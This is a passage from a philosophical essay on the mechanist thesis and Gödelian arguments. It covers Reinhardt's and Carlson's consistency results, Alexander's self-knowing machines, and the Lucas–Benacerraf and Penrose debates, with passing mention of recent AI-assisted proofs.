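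A machine may fail to recognize its own program even if it could write that program out in an afternoon, so the complexity that Benacerraf suspected is not the reason here.

Reinhardt stated the weak thesis slightly differently from the table, as a variant of the Church–Turing thesis: if you can prove, for every number with a given property, that it has the property, then some program prints exactly the numbers with that property. Given axiom 4, the two versions are equivalent. He thought "Turing's thesis" would be a suitable name, because Turing held that the theorem-proving of an idealized mathematician is essentially mechanical.

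In the first version of his paper, he also claimed to prove the strong thesis. Andrej Scedrov found an error in the proof, and in the published version the strong thesis is a conjecture.

The strong thesis adds to the weak one that the mind knows mechanism is true. Reinhardt points out that this kind of addition is not safe in general, because a statement can be consistent with the axioms even when the claim that the mind knows it is not. Let γ be a truth that you cannot prove. Then "γ is true, and I cannot prove γ" is consistent with the axioms, but "I know that γ is true and that I cannot prove γ" is a contradiction. The weak thesis itself implies that there are truths like γ.

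Löb's reading of K cannot be adapted to the strong thesis either, because, as Reinhardt and the logician de Jongh observed, it makes the strong thesis false for any reasonable choice of the system P. As we have seen, a mind that knows the strong thesis knows that there is some truth it cannot prove. On Löb's reading, this would mean that P proves that some sentence is unprovable in P. P would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if P is consistent. The same argument applies to any stronger system chosen in place of P.

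### Carlson's proof

Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. His proof is hard and relies on detailed facts about infinite numbers. Alexander's *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a somewhat weaker theorem by the same general strategy with much simpler mathematics, and the main idea is easiest to follow there.

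Let T be a list of axioms containing the axioms of arithmetic, axioms 1 to 4, the weak thesis, and, for everything on the list, the statement that the mind knows it. So T includes the strong thesis. We read Kφ as "φ follows from T" and want to show that everything in T is true on this reading.

Most of the axioms in T are easy to show true. Applying modus ponens to consequences of T gives another consequence of T, so axiom 2 is true. The weak thesis is true because a program can list the axioms in T and print whatever follows from them. The strong thesis requires the weak thesis to follow from T, which it does because the weak thesis is one of the axioms.

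The problem is factivity, which on this reading amounts to the claim that whatever follows from T is true. This holds if all the axioms in T are true. But factivity is one of those axioms, so we would have to know that it is true before we could show that it is.

Giving knowledge a date avoids the circularity. Signs K_0, K_1, K_2 and so on replace K, where K_5φ means that the mind knows φ by time 5. The date on any K must be later than all the dates inside the formula it governs. For example, KKφ may become K_7K_3φ but not K_3K_7φ, since at time 3 the mind has no information about time 7. Each axiom in T now has many dated versions. Let K_5φ be true if φ follows from dated axioms in which every date is earlier than 5, and similarly for the other times.

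Factivity for time 5 is then the claim that if the mind knows φ by time 5, φ is true. To prove it, we need only know that the axioms with dates earlier than 5 are true. These don't include the factivity axiom for time 5, because it contains the date 5. So we can prove the axioms true in order of their dates, relying only on earlier ones.

This shows that the dated axioms are true, but T has no dates, so we have to remove them again. The finite times are not enough for this. A first infinite time, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite times. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω·2, which comes after all of those, and later by ω·3 and the rest. Set theorists call these times ordinal numbers. We can argue by induction on them as before, because if a claim failed at some time, there would be a first time at which it failed.

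Suppose someone uses dated axioms with the dates 3, ω + 5 and ω·2 to prove a sentence that contains no K. Replacing ω + 5 with 4 and ω·2 with 5 throughout the proof keeps the dates in the same order. The rule for dates concerns only their order, so the altered axioms are still axioms and the altered proof is still a proof, now with only finite dates. Any proof can be altered this way, because it contains finitely many dates and there are infinitely many finite dates to replace them with.

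So whatever the mind will ever know about ordinary arithmetic, it knows by time ω. Alexander proves the corresponding fact for sentences that mention dates. If a sentence mentions only dates before ω·2 and the mind ever knows it, it does so by ω·2, and the same holds for ω·3 and so on. This is the "collapse" in his title, and it lets us drop the dates. For a sentence φ of arithmetic, the undated KKφ is true exactly when K_{ω·2}K_ωφ is. Since all the dated axioms are true, so are the undated ones, including factivity.

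T can contain known factivity and the strong thesis without running into the contradiction of the seven steps because T does not contain the statement that K means "follows from T". We gave K that meaning from outside T. If we added it to T as an axiom, together with the statement that the mind knows it, the mind would know which program prints its knowledge, and T would be inconsistent.

Alexander's theorem requires the mind to know less about its own reasoning than Carlson's does. The mind has to know only those instances of axiom 2 in which K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ. Without this restriction, some dated versions of the axiom would fail. If φ contains more layers of K than ψ, the date for knowing φ may be later than the date for knowing ψ, so the mind would have to draw a conclusion before it had learned one of the premises. Alexander also drops axiom 4 and adds a technical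 axiom about truths of logic.

Carlson's theorem covers the axioms in full, but its proof requires a far longer series of times. In his proof, the collapse happens at multiples of the ordinal ε₀, which comes after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every further tower of this kind. Gentzen needed the same ordinal to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Carlson's induction runs up to ε₀·ω, while Alexander's stops at ω·ω.

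The simpler method shows that little depends on the exact choice of axioms. Alexander proves that if the rest of a machine's knowledge meets a certain technical condition, the machine can also know that it is always right, and everything it knows will still be true. Knowing that it is some machine or other meets the condition. So a machine can know both things about itself, as Reinhardt conjectured.

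### What this means for arguments against mechanism

By Reinhardt's theorem, adding the weak thesis to the axioms of epistemic arithmetic produces no contradiction. A valid argument from those axioms that no program matches the mind would produce one, so there is no such argument. By Carlson's theorem, there is not even a valid argument from them that the mind could never know that it is a machine. Koellner states both results for EAT, which also has the truth predicate.

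Koellner thinks this settles the matter for Lucas's arguments and for the early ones of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who took up Lucas's line of thought in 1989. That seems right to me only if EAT contains everything Lucas and Penrose assume, a condition Koellner states himself. It seems to him that it does, but he can't be certain because they never list their assumptions. To refute mechanism this way, one would have to find a further plausible principle about proof that EAT lacks, or change the framework. Penrose's later argument changes the framework and needs a stronger notion of truth.

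Koellner also suggests where the arguments may have gone wrong. The incompleteness theorems support the claim that there is no program that you can know to be yours, ¬∃e K(K = W_e). In English, this is easy to confuse with the claim that no program is yours, ¬∃e (K = W_e), which differs from it by a single K.

The consistency theorems don't support mechanism, because the same axioms are also consistent with its being false, which is much easier to prove. If Kφ is read as "φ is true", all five axioms hold, since a truth of logic is true, modus ponens preserves truth, whatever is true is true, and so on. But no program prints all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, so the weak thesis fails. The axioms therefore fit a mind that knows every arithmetical truth as well as they fit the theorem-prover with a short program in Reinhardt's reading, so they are little help in deciding which of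 the two we resemble.

The theorems also do not show that the axioms fit any actual person. The axioms assume a knower who knows all the truths of logic, which nobody does, and Koellner doubts that the idealized notion of proof behind the axioms is clear enough to work with.

If the axioms attribute too much knowledge to the mind, mechanism is still consistent with whichever axioms remain after some are removed, because removing an axiom cannot create a contradiction. An opponent of mechanism who gives up some of the axioms also has less to argue from. But the proof that you cannot know your own program could fail if axioms are removed, because it relies on premises such as your knowing that everything you can prove is true.

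## Alexander: a machine that knows its program but not its own reliability

Samuel Alexander dropped that premise and kept nearly everything else. *A machine that knows its own code* constructs a machine that proves only truths and knows exactly which program prints them, but does not know that everything it proves is true. Gödel had allowed for such a case in his conversation with Wang.

### How a program can use its own text

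The construction has to put the machine's index into the machine's own axioms. This seems impossible at first, because the axioms determine what the machine can prove and therefore which programs match it. Changing the index changes what the machine can prove, so the new index may be wrong too.

There is a similar difficulty with writing a program that prints its own text. The program can't simply contain a full copy of itself in quotation marks, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole. But it can contain a copy of one part and construct the rest. This line in the programming language Python does so:

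```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first instruction stores the text between the quotation marks under the name s. In that text, %r marks a gap and %% stands for one percent sign. The second instruction fills the gap in s with s itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly the line above. Gödel's sentence G arises in the same way, when the number of a formula goes into the gap in that formula.

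A program that can construct its own text can also do other things with it. The next line counts the characters instead of printing them:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 51, which is its own length. A longer program could work out its own index or run a copy of itself.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general fact in 1938, and it now has the name "recursion theorem". Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns the index of one program into the index of another. Then there is a program e such that

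W_e = W_f(e),

so that e and f(e) print the same things, though they may be different programs. To write e, combine three instructions: construct your own text, apply f to it, and run the program that results. Whatever f(e) prints, e then prints too.

None of these programs knows anything about itself in the sense of this debate. The second line of Python prints a number that is its own length, but it does not state that the number is its length, let alone prove it. For that, a machine needs axioms about what it can prove.

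### The construction

For each number n, let Σ(n) be the following list of axioms:

- the truths of logic and the axioms of arithmetic;
- axioms 1, 2 and 4 of epistemic arithmetic, on logic, modus ponens and knowing that one knows;
- for each sentence φ, the statement that Kφ holds if and only if program n prints φ;
- for everything on the list, the statement that the machine knows it.

Factivity, axiom 3 of epistemic arithmetic, is not on the list.

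We now read Kφ as "φ follows from Σ(n)". The third item is then false for almost any n. For instance, if program n prints nothing, it does not print "1 + 1 = 2", although this follows from Σ(n). We need an n for which program n prints exactly the consequences of Σ(n).

The recursion theorem supplies one. Given any n, you can mechanically write a program that lists the axioms in Σ(n) and prints whatever follows from them. Let f(n) be the index of that program. By the theorem, there is an e such that programs e and f(e) have the same output, so program e prints exactly the consequences of Σ(e). When it runs, it constructs its own text, works out its index, writes down the axioms with that index in them, and deduces their consequences.

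With this choice of e, the third item is true for every φ. The other axioms are also true, for much the same reasons as in Carlson's case. Since all the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. Therefore Kφ → φ holds for every φ, which means the machine is factive, although we did not include factivity among its axioms.

This last step is easy because factivity was not among the axioms we had to check for truth. Carlson did have to check it, which is why he needed his long series of dated kinds of knowledge. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) gives the same reason why his problem took so much more work.

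The machine can follow part of our reasoning about it. It knows arithmetic, and the proof that program e prints exactly the consequences of Σ(e) is ordinary arithmetic. But it cannot conclude from this that all these consequences are true.

### What the machine cannot prove about itself

Alexander presents the result as half of a dichotomy. A machine that satisfies the other axioms can know exactly which program it is, or, as Carlson showed, it can know that it is always right and that it is some program or other. Alexander's seven steps show that it can't know both which program it is and that it is always right.

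Löb's theorem shows how much Alexander's machine can know about its own reliability. The machine knows that "I can prove φ" and "program e prints φ" are equivalent. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "if I can prove φ, then φ" only when it can prove φ anyway. So it knows that each of its theorems is true if provable, but it never learns this about a sentence it can't prove.

We know that the machine will never prove "0 = 1", but the machine itself can't know this, because it would then have proved Con(e). It also can't identify any other sentence that it can't prove. It knows that everything follows from a contradiction, so if it knew that it could never prove some particular sentence, it could infer that it is consistent. Even knowing only that such a sentence exists would be enough. Carlson's machine does know that one exists, so Alexander's machine gains knowledge of its index but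 loses all knowledge of its own limits.

Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, found what looks like an exception. Say that a program accepts a number if it answers 1 when someone gives it that number. Because Alexander's machine knows its own code, it can find a program d that accepts exactly those numbers x for which the machine knows that program x accepts x. Now let x be d itself. The machine knows that

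K(d accepts d) ↔ d accepts d.

Read from left to right, this means the machine knows that if it can prove that d accepts d, then d accepts d. This is an instance of factivity. Aldini and colleagues conclude that a universal machine, one that can run any program, knows its own factivity if it knows which machine it is.

The derivation supports much less than that, because it yields factivity for only one sentence. The machine can prove that sentence by an ordinary use of Löb's theorem, so it trusts itself about whether d accepts d for the same reason that it trusts itself about 1 + 1 = 2.

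### Machines that know one another

A machine that can't know its own reliability may still know the reliability of another machine. Suppose machines A and B have indexes a and b, each knows both indexes, and B also knows that whatever A proves is true. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, shows that this is possible, for two machines or for infinitely many. The proof uses the recursion theorem once to get a program that prints what every machine can prove and labels each sentence with the machine that can prove it. This program supplies all the indexes. We then check in order that each machine's axioms are true. A's axioms are true for the same reasons as before. B also has axioms that A is always right, and we have just established that these are true.

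B has A's program and knows that A is sound, so it can write down A's Gödel sentence and prove it, which A can't do. B can do this even though it is a machine. Lucas proposes to do the same to any machine that a mechanist shows him, so he needs to be able to do it to every machine, whereas B can do it only to machines that it knows to be reliable.

A cannot return the trust. Suppose that A also knew that B is always right.

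1. B knows that A is always right, so B proves Con(a), the arithmetical statement that A is consistent.
2. A knows B's program and can run it until Con(a) appears. So A can prove that B proves Con(a).
3. Since A knows that B is always right, A concludes Con(a).
4. A has now proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, A is inconsistent.

The same reasoning rules out longer circles, in which A trusts B, B trusts C and C trusts A. Trust has to run in one direction, from higher machines to lower ones.

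For infinitely many machines, Alexander assumes that the order is well-founded, which means that you cannot keep going down from one machine to a lower one for ever. In his first result, every machine knows the exact program of every machine, including its own, and knows that all those below it are reliable. In his second, every machine knows that it and those below it are reliable, but it knows the exact programs only of those below it. It knows only that each of the others, including itself, has some program. The original dichotomy thus reappears at every level, but only in what a machine knows about itself, since it can know both the exact programs and the reliability of the machines below it.

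It is less obvious why the order must have no endless descent, since an endless chain contains no circle. Arithmetic alone does not exclude every such chain. Alexander proves that both results also hold for some orders that descend forever, though his proof is indirect and gives no example. The chains become impossible once the machines know a little about the ordinal numbers, which Carlson used as dates.

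*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the argument in its simplest form. One machine "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. Programs can name ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals itself names the smallest ordinal larger than all of them. For example, a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω.

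Suppose that B totally endorses A. B can then write a program p that prints every name that A can prove to be the name of an ordinal. B knows that A is truthful, so B knows that everything p prints is the name of an ordinal. It follows that p is also the name of an ordinal, and B knows this. The ordinal that p names is larger than any that A can recognize from a name, so B can recognize larger ordinals than A can. Since no series of ordinals descends forever, no chain of machines can continue forever with each totally endorsing the next.

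A machine that totally endorsed itself would have to reach further than it does, which is impossible. This is a second proof that no machine which knows these rudiments can know both its program and its truthfulness. The machines in this proof don't even need to know about addition and multiplication. The proof also doesn't use a Gödel sentence, so someone who suspects that the impossibility is a trick of self-referential sentences can't dismiss it by finding fault with that sentence.

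Alexander proposes measuring a machine's intelligence by the height it reaches, and argues on this basis that if a machine designs another and knows its code and truthfulness, the designer must be the more intelligent of the two. The argument about chains does not depend on this proposal.

### Accepting a listing as one's own

Opponents of Alexander's kind of machine hold that nobody could learn their own program and still doubt whether it is sound. Penrose argued in 1994 that a mathematician who believes a certain formal system underlies his mathematical understanding also believes that the system is sound, since it would be unreasonable to disbelieve the basis of his own convictions. The mathematician would then also believe the system's Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove, so he could not consistently go on believing that the system underlies everything he understands.

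McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, rejects the first step. A program's listing specifies how a computer passes from one state to the next. These rules can work perfectly even when the sentences the computer prints are false. McDermott imagines a program that answers any input P with "P and not-P", except that it gives sensible answers about whether the earth is flat. It contradicts itself on almost every subject but is still right about that one, because nothing makes it print everything that follows from what it prints. If someone showed McDermott a listing and claimed that it embodied him, he would have good reason to think that its conclusions were not always correct.

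The history of mathematics supports McDermott here. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood published a flaw in it in 1890. The theorem itself turned out to be true. Penrose replies to such cases by setting aside slips and considering only conclusions that are "unassailable". McDermott objects that Penrose never explains how a conclusion could be reached informally and yet be guaranteed correct.

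This seems to me decisive against an actual person's claim to infallibility, but it is weaker against the idealized mathematician, who makes no slips and draws every consequence. McDermott's reader of the listing concludes that he is sometimes wrong, whereas the idealized mathematician never is. Alexander's machine covers this harder case. It is always right and knows all the consequences of what it knows, yet it accepts a listing as its own without being able to prove the listing sound. Lacking that proof is different from disbelieving in the basis of its convictions, so the machine is not unreasonable in Penrose's sense.

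### Whether a person would miss it, and whether it is still knowledge

A person in the machine's position would notice that she couldn't draw some ordinary conclusions. A mathematician who is asked whether she will ever correctly prove that 0 = 1 will immediately say no, but Alexander's machine can't prove this about itself. A mathematician also moves easily from "someone could prove this" to "this is true", even before she has seen a proof. The reasoning about G makes the same move when it supposes that G is false, infers that G would then be provable, and concludes that G is true. The machine can infer that G would be provable if G were false, but it can't go on to conclude that G is true.

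The machine lacks only a proof of its own reliability, and the mathematician may not have one either. Her confidence that she will never prove 0 = 1 may rest on her long experience of mathematics, or on the axioms seeming obviously true. Such evidence is compatible with Alexander's theorem. If it is all she has, she could learn her program and give up only the claim that her reliability is a mathematical theorem. Some philosophers think she has more than this, because she can see that her axioms are true and that her methods of proof preserve truth. Others think nobody could coherently know this about all their own proofs.

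A more basic objection is that it is unclear how K could stand for knowledge if the machine does not know that Kφ implies φ. It seems to be part of the meaning of "know" that only truths can be known, and a mind that did not know this would hardly have the concept of knowledge.

I think the answer is that "know" has two possible meanings here. K can stand for whatever the mind will eventually prove by its own methods, or only for what it will prove and is right about. In Alexander's machine the two coincide, but the machine can't prove that they do. If K includes truth, factivity holds by definition, but the machine can't know that program e prints exactly what it knows. If K means only what the machine will prove, the machine can know that e prints exactly this, but not that all the output is true. Reinhardt's theorem-prover was in the first situation, since it could write out its short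 program but not recognize it as its own. Both machines can inspect their programs, but neither can prove that its program prints nothing false.

On either reading, each theorem of Alexander's machine is true, and the machine has derived it from true axioms. For its theorems of arithmetic, this looks like knowledge by any ordinary standard. A schoolchild can know that there are infinitely many primes by proving it, without first proving that all her proofs are correct. The machine's statement that it is program e is a weaker case, because Alexander put it among the axioms and the machine did not discover it. A machine given a slightly different number might hold a false belief about its program just as firmly. Some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a reliable source, and Alexander's proof is certainly reliable. Others would want the machine to have grounds of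 its own, and its only ground is the arithmetical fact that program e prints the consequences of Σ(e). The person with the printout is in a still weaker position, because nobody has a proof that the number on it is the right one.

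## Lucas: mechanism without a named program says nothing

If nobody can prove that the number on the printout is the right one, a mechanist may prefer to give no number and say only that there is one. In *Satan Stultified*, his 1968 reply to Benacerraf, Lucas answers that such a mechanist has not said anything. His complaint follows from how he understands his 1961 argument. He describes it as a scheme for disproving any particular version of mechanism that somebody puts forward, not a direct proof that minds are more than machines. The mechanist first names a machine, and Lucas then applies Gödel's reasoning to it.

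Benacerraf had objected that another machine might do the same. Lucas agrees, but replies that the mechanist had not claimed Lucas was that other machine. If the mechanist now says Lucas is some other machine, Lucas asks "Which other machine?" and repeats his argument. He concedes that for everything he can do, some machine may be able to do it. He insists only that each machine is unable to do something he can do, which would be enough to show that he is none of them.

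Lucas also claims only to see that certain sentences are true, not to "prove" more than a machine can, because he takes every proof to be a proof in some formal system. This claim is vaguer than the one Benacerraf examined, but it lets Lucas answer Benacerraf's suggestion that a machine might informally convince itself of its own Gödel sentence without proving it from its axioms. Lucas replies that everything a machine does, including informal persuasion, follows from its program. If W_e contains every sentence the machine puts forward as true, by whatever route, then a consistent machine never puts forward its Gödel sentence.

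### The challenge

Benacerraf is willing to suppose that Lucas could fault every program submitted by a human mechanist, who can submit only programs simple enough to devise himself. But Benacerraf complains that Lucas first claimed he could fault any machine, and has quietly narrowed this to any machine the mechanist can construct. He adds that even if the mechanist can never produce a consistent machine that proves every truth, it doesn't follow that Lucas can supply the missing truth, which is the point in dispute.

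Lucas protests that this turns the argument into a contest of wits. He says the mechanist's cleverness doesn't matter, because an idealized and immortal Lucas could find the flaw even in a machine submitted by Satan.

Satan has no trouble with complicated programs, so Benacerraf's remark about human limits no longer applies. But it is not clear that Lucas would still win. Suppose that mechanism is true and Satan submits the right program, e. By Benacerraf's argument, Lucas can't prove Con(e), so he can't establish the Gödel sentence. The claim that he would win anyway assumes that no such program exists. Lucas may therefore beat every human opponent without showing much. Beating Satan would show a great deal, but Lucas has given no reason to expect that he would.

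### Telling consistent programs from inconsistent ones

Satan could also submit inconsistent programs. An inconsistent program prints every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so that Gödel sentence is false. If Lucas announced the Gödel sentence of every program he was shown, he would sometimes announce falsehoods, so he has to know which programs are consistent.

Koellner's example of how hard this can be, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, was ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. That example is now out of date. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language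 in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct, so the system in Koellner's example is consistent.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (20 is the sum of 3 and 17), can take its place. In September 2026 the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, which requires only that each of the two numbers have an odd number of prime factors. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes this as a possible key to the original conjecture. The original was still unsolved on 4 December 2026, when Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished it from a deliberately faulty computer version.

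Suppose a program prints everything that follows from ordinary arithmetic together with Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a proof in arithmetic can show this by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers. The program then prints both the conjecture and its negation, so it is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the program's axioms are true, so the program is consistent. Anyone who can tell whether this program is consistent can therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture.

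Lucas might answer that an idealized mathematician would eventually settle the question. Koellner anticipates this answer, and it is a reasonable hope for any one question, such as the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. But Lucas needs a mathematician who can tell whether any given program is consistent. The same construction turns any claim that every number passes some test a computer can carry out into a question about whether a program is consistent. Such a mathematician could therefore settle all claims of this kind, including the claim that a given program will never stop. No program can do that, so the mathematician would not be a machine. As Koellner says, one can't start an argument against mechanism by assuming this ability, because that already assumes the conclusion.

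### Taking the premise from the mechanist

Lucas admits that there is no general recipe for consistency proofs, so he gets the missing premise, that the machine is consistent, from the mechanist. Anyone who claims that Lucas is machine T must grant that T is consistent, since otherwise T could not be a candidate for his mind. Lucas can then produce T's Gödel sentence as true.

Lucas also puts the argument more directly, by asking the mechanist, rather than the machine, whether T can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, T is inconsistent, so it can't be Lucas. If he says no, there is a sentence T can't prove, so T is consistent, the Gödel sentence is true, and Lucas can assert it although T can't. Lucas says that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer can hardly know T well enough to identify it with anyone.

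In this exchange Lucas has help that T lacks. He can establish the Gödel sentence only because someone he trusts has told him that T is consistent. A machine that could take in the same information would print the sentence too. The mechanist claimed that T prints what Lucas can prove unaided, and what Lucas infers from the mechanist's testimony doesn't contradict that claim. David Lewis made a similar objection in 1979.

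If the mechanist offers T only as a conjecture, Lucas does not even have testimony he can rely on. He then has to suppose for the sake of argument that T is consistent. Hilary Putnam had objected that the following inference is invalid:

- I can see that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true.
- Therefore, if T is consistent, I can see that its Gödel sentence is true.

Lucas defends it by arguing that while he is supposing T is consistent, he is entitled to use that supposition, so he can see that the sentence is true.

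Within the supposition, he can conclude that the sentence is true, but not that he can see that it is true. If we suppose that it is raining in Lima, it follows that the streets there are wet, but not that you can see they are wet. In epistemic arithmetic, you may put K in front of a conclusion only if you know the premises, not if you merely suppose them.

Lucas also points out that Putnam's position is awkward in the first person. Putnam can say that T is consistent but Lucas can't see that its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas can't comfortably say this of himself, because by granting that T is consistent he seems to grant all he needs to see that the sentence is true. But many true things are awkward to say of oneself. For example, "It is raining and I don't know that it is" may well be true of someone, though that person could never know it.

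So a mechanist can name a program as a hypothesis, produce evidence for it, and turn out to be right. Lucas can't refute him merely by writing down the program's Gödel sentence. Benacerraf's argument implied only that if the hypothesis is true, Lucas can't prove it.

The mechanist could instead say that Lucas is an inconsistent machine. Lucas replies that when mathematicians find a contradiction they repair it, as they did when Ernst Zermelo's axioms replaced the first, inconsistent theory of sets. He concludes that a rational agent produces a series of formal systems, and that no formal rule captures how the agent corrects them. But a computer can also withdraw sentences. The sentences that a self-correcting program prints and never withdraws may form a set that no program prints exactly. If minds are like this, mechanism as defined here could be false even if minds do nothing that a computer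 can't.

### The mechanist who names no program

Lucas is harshest on the mechanist who tells someone "You are a machine" and, when asked which machine, can only reply that it is that person. Lucas calls this "a position too empty to be worth holding". The reply tells the person only that he is himself, which he already knows.

Lucas also accuses the unspecific mechanist of omega-inconsistency. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, of each individual number, that it does not. Such a theory need not contradict itself, because no one proof covers all the numbers at once, but it can't be true of the ordinary numbers. Lucas's reason for the accusation is that the mechanist holds that some program matches Lucas, while for each particular program there is an argument that it doesn't.

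The arguments about particular programs show only that, for each program e, Lucas can't prove that e matches him. To conclude that e doesn't match him, Lucas says that he could check whether e prints only sentences he can prove, and that if it did, he would know it. Benacerraf had already questioned whether being able to prove everything a program prints means being able to prove that one can.

Reinhardt's consistency proof answers the accusation of omega-inconsistency, because his reading of K makes the weak mechanistic thesis true of the ordinary numbers, and no omega-inconsistent theory could be true of them. To show that mechanism without a named program is omega-inconsistent, Lucas needs assumptions beyond the axioms of epistemic arithmetic.

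### What the thesis says

Contrary to Lucas's remaining charge, mechanism has content even when it names no program. The claim that some program prints exactly what a mind can prove could be false, whereas a claim with no content, such as "you are yourself", is true however things are. The table assumes that the mind satisfies the axioms of epistemic arithmetic.

| Statement | If some program matches the mind | If none does |
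|---|---|---|
| A program could list everything the mind can prove. | True | False |
| There are absolutely unsolvable problems. | True | Undetermined |
| Some program matches the mind, but the mind can't prove of it that it does. | True | False |
| The mind can prove of some program, given by its code, that it matches. | False | False |

A mind that is not a machine also can't prove that it is running a particular program, because the claim would be false. The last row may therefore be surprising, since people often present this inability as the distinctive consequence of mechanism. Mechanism is distinctive in implying that one such claim is true and the mind can't prove it. It also implies that some polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions although the mind could never prove this, and it rules out a mind that could prove, of every program that runs for ever, that it does. These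 are substantial claims about what mathematics is possible, and one can make them without naming a program.

Lucas's complaint does fit mechanism if the thesis covers only the theorems a person actually proves in a lifetime. Benacerraf remarks that the actual output of any actual person is "very finite", and a program can print any finite list if someone writes the list into it. Mechanism about those theorems is therefore true but uninformative. The thesis gains content when it covers everything the person can prove, including infinitely many sentences that the person will never reach.

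Mathematicians often prove that something exists without producing it, and they don't regard such results as empty. The formula li(x) estimates how many primes there are up to x. The estimate has never been below the true count in any case up to 10^19. Yet there is a proof that it falls below somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*. Nobody has counted the primes up to a number that large, but the theorem still matters because it refutes a guess that all the calculations supported.

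Lucas could fairly reply that someone with unlimited time could find such a number by counting. Unlimited time wouldn't let you identify your own program with mathematical certainty. A closer comparison uses an absolutely unsolvable yes-or-no problem, A, and two one-line programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". One of them prints the right answer to A, but nobody could ever prove which. The claim that one of them is right has almost no content because it follows from logic alone, not because nobody can identify the right program. Mechanism doesn't follow from logic, or even from the axioms of epistemic arithmetic.

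Lucas adds that mechanism can worry us only if someone could in principle know our program and use it to predict all our actions infallibly. That is a test of whether mechanism threatens human freedom, and a thesis about which theorems a mind can prove could not pass it. Also, a person whose behaviour followed from a program would be just as determined even if nobody could read the program or predict their actions.

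### What would count as evidence

Some evidence bears on whether a matching program exists without favouring any particular one. If neuroscientists found that a computer could simulate everything in the brain that matters for thought, as accurately as thought requires, mechanism would become more likely. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence in the same direction. It removes one reason for doubt, that no program seemed capable of deep mathematics, but it doesn't show that a program matches everything a person could prove.

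Evidence could also count against mechanism. One example would be the discovery of a process in the brain that affects reasoning and that no program can simulate. Another would be a person who predicted whether each of a million programs would ever stop, when every known method had failed on those programs, and whose answers were all later proved correct. This would not refute mechanism, because a program could have all million answers built in. But a brain is very unlikely to happen to contain such a list, so mechanism would become much less probable.

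### Whether Lucas may demand a name

Lucas's demand is fair by the standards of constructivist mathematics. Constructivists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, accept that there is a number with some property only if they have a method for finding one and a proof that it has the property. A constructivist who says that some program matches his mind is therefore claiming that he can find the program and prove that it matches. That claim is the super-strong thesis, which contradicts the axioms of epistemic arithmetic.

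The constructivist view of negation suits Lucas even better. On this view, proving that something is false means having a method for turning any supposed proof of it into a contradiction. Lucas has such a method, because he can derive a contradiction from any supposed proof that a given program is his. So a constructivist who uses "proof" to mean whatever he himself can prove may say he has proved that no program matches him.

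Benacerraf could accept every step of this. In 1933 Gödel proposed translating constructive statements into classical ones by inserting "it is provable that" at the right places, and Shapiro later extended the idea to arithmetic. Under such a translation, the constructivist's "no program matches me" becomes "there is no program that I can prove to match me". The constructivist and Benacerraf would then agree about what has been proved and disagree only about whether there is any fact beyond that.

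On the classical view, there may be a fact about which program a mind is running, even if nobody can know it. A classical mathematician holds that a program either stops or runs for ever, even if nobody can find out which. Most mathematicians work this way, and so does the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axiom of choice among the proof's three basic assumptions, and in Lean that axiom yields the principle that every statement is either true or false. Lucas reasons classically too. He says that every machine is either consistent or inconsistent, and that he may consider each case without knowing which is true. So he can hardly object in principle to a mechanist who says that some program matches him but doesn't know which.

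The choice between the two readings depends on whether "what this mind can prove" picks out a definite set of sentences, whether or not anyone can say which sentences are in it. The claim that it does is harder to accept than the classical view of programs. Whether a program ever stops depends only on its instructions, which fix every step, but whether a mind could prove a certain sentence, given unlimited time and attention, depends on how one fills in abilities that no actual mind has. If there is one correct way to fill them in, either some program prints the resulting set or none does, and a mechanist who names no program has still said something true or false. If several ways are equally good, a program might match the mind on one of them and not on another, and the mechanist would first have to say which he meant.

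## Penrose: an unknowable program could not have evolved

Roger Penrose grants that a mechanist who names no program has made a real claim, but he thinks the claim is very unlikely to be true. In chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he asks what could have produced a program that matches human mathematical ability but that we can't recognize. Nine commentators discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose (1996) answered them in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*.

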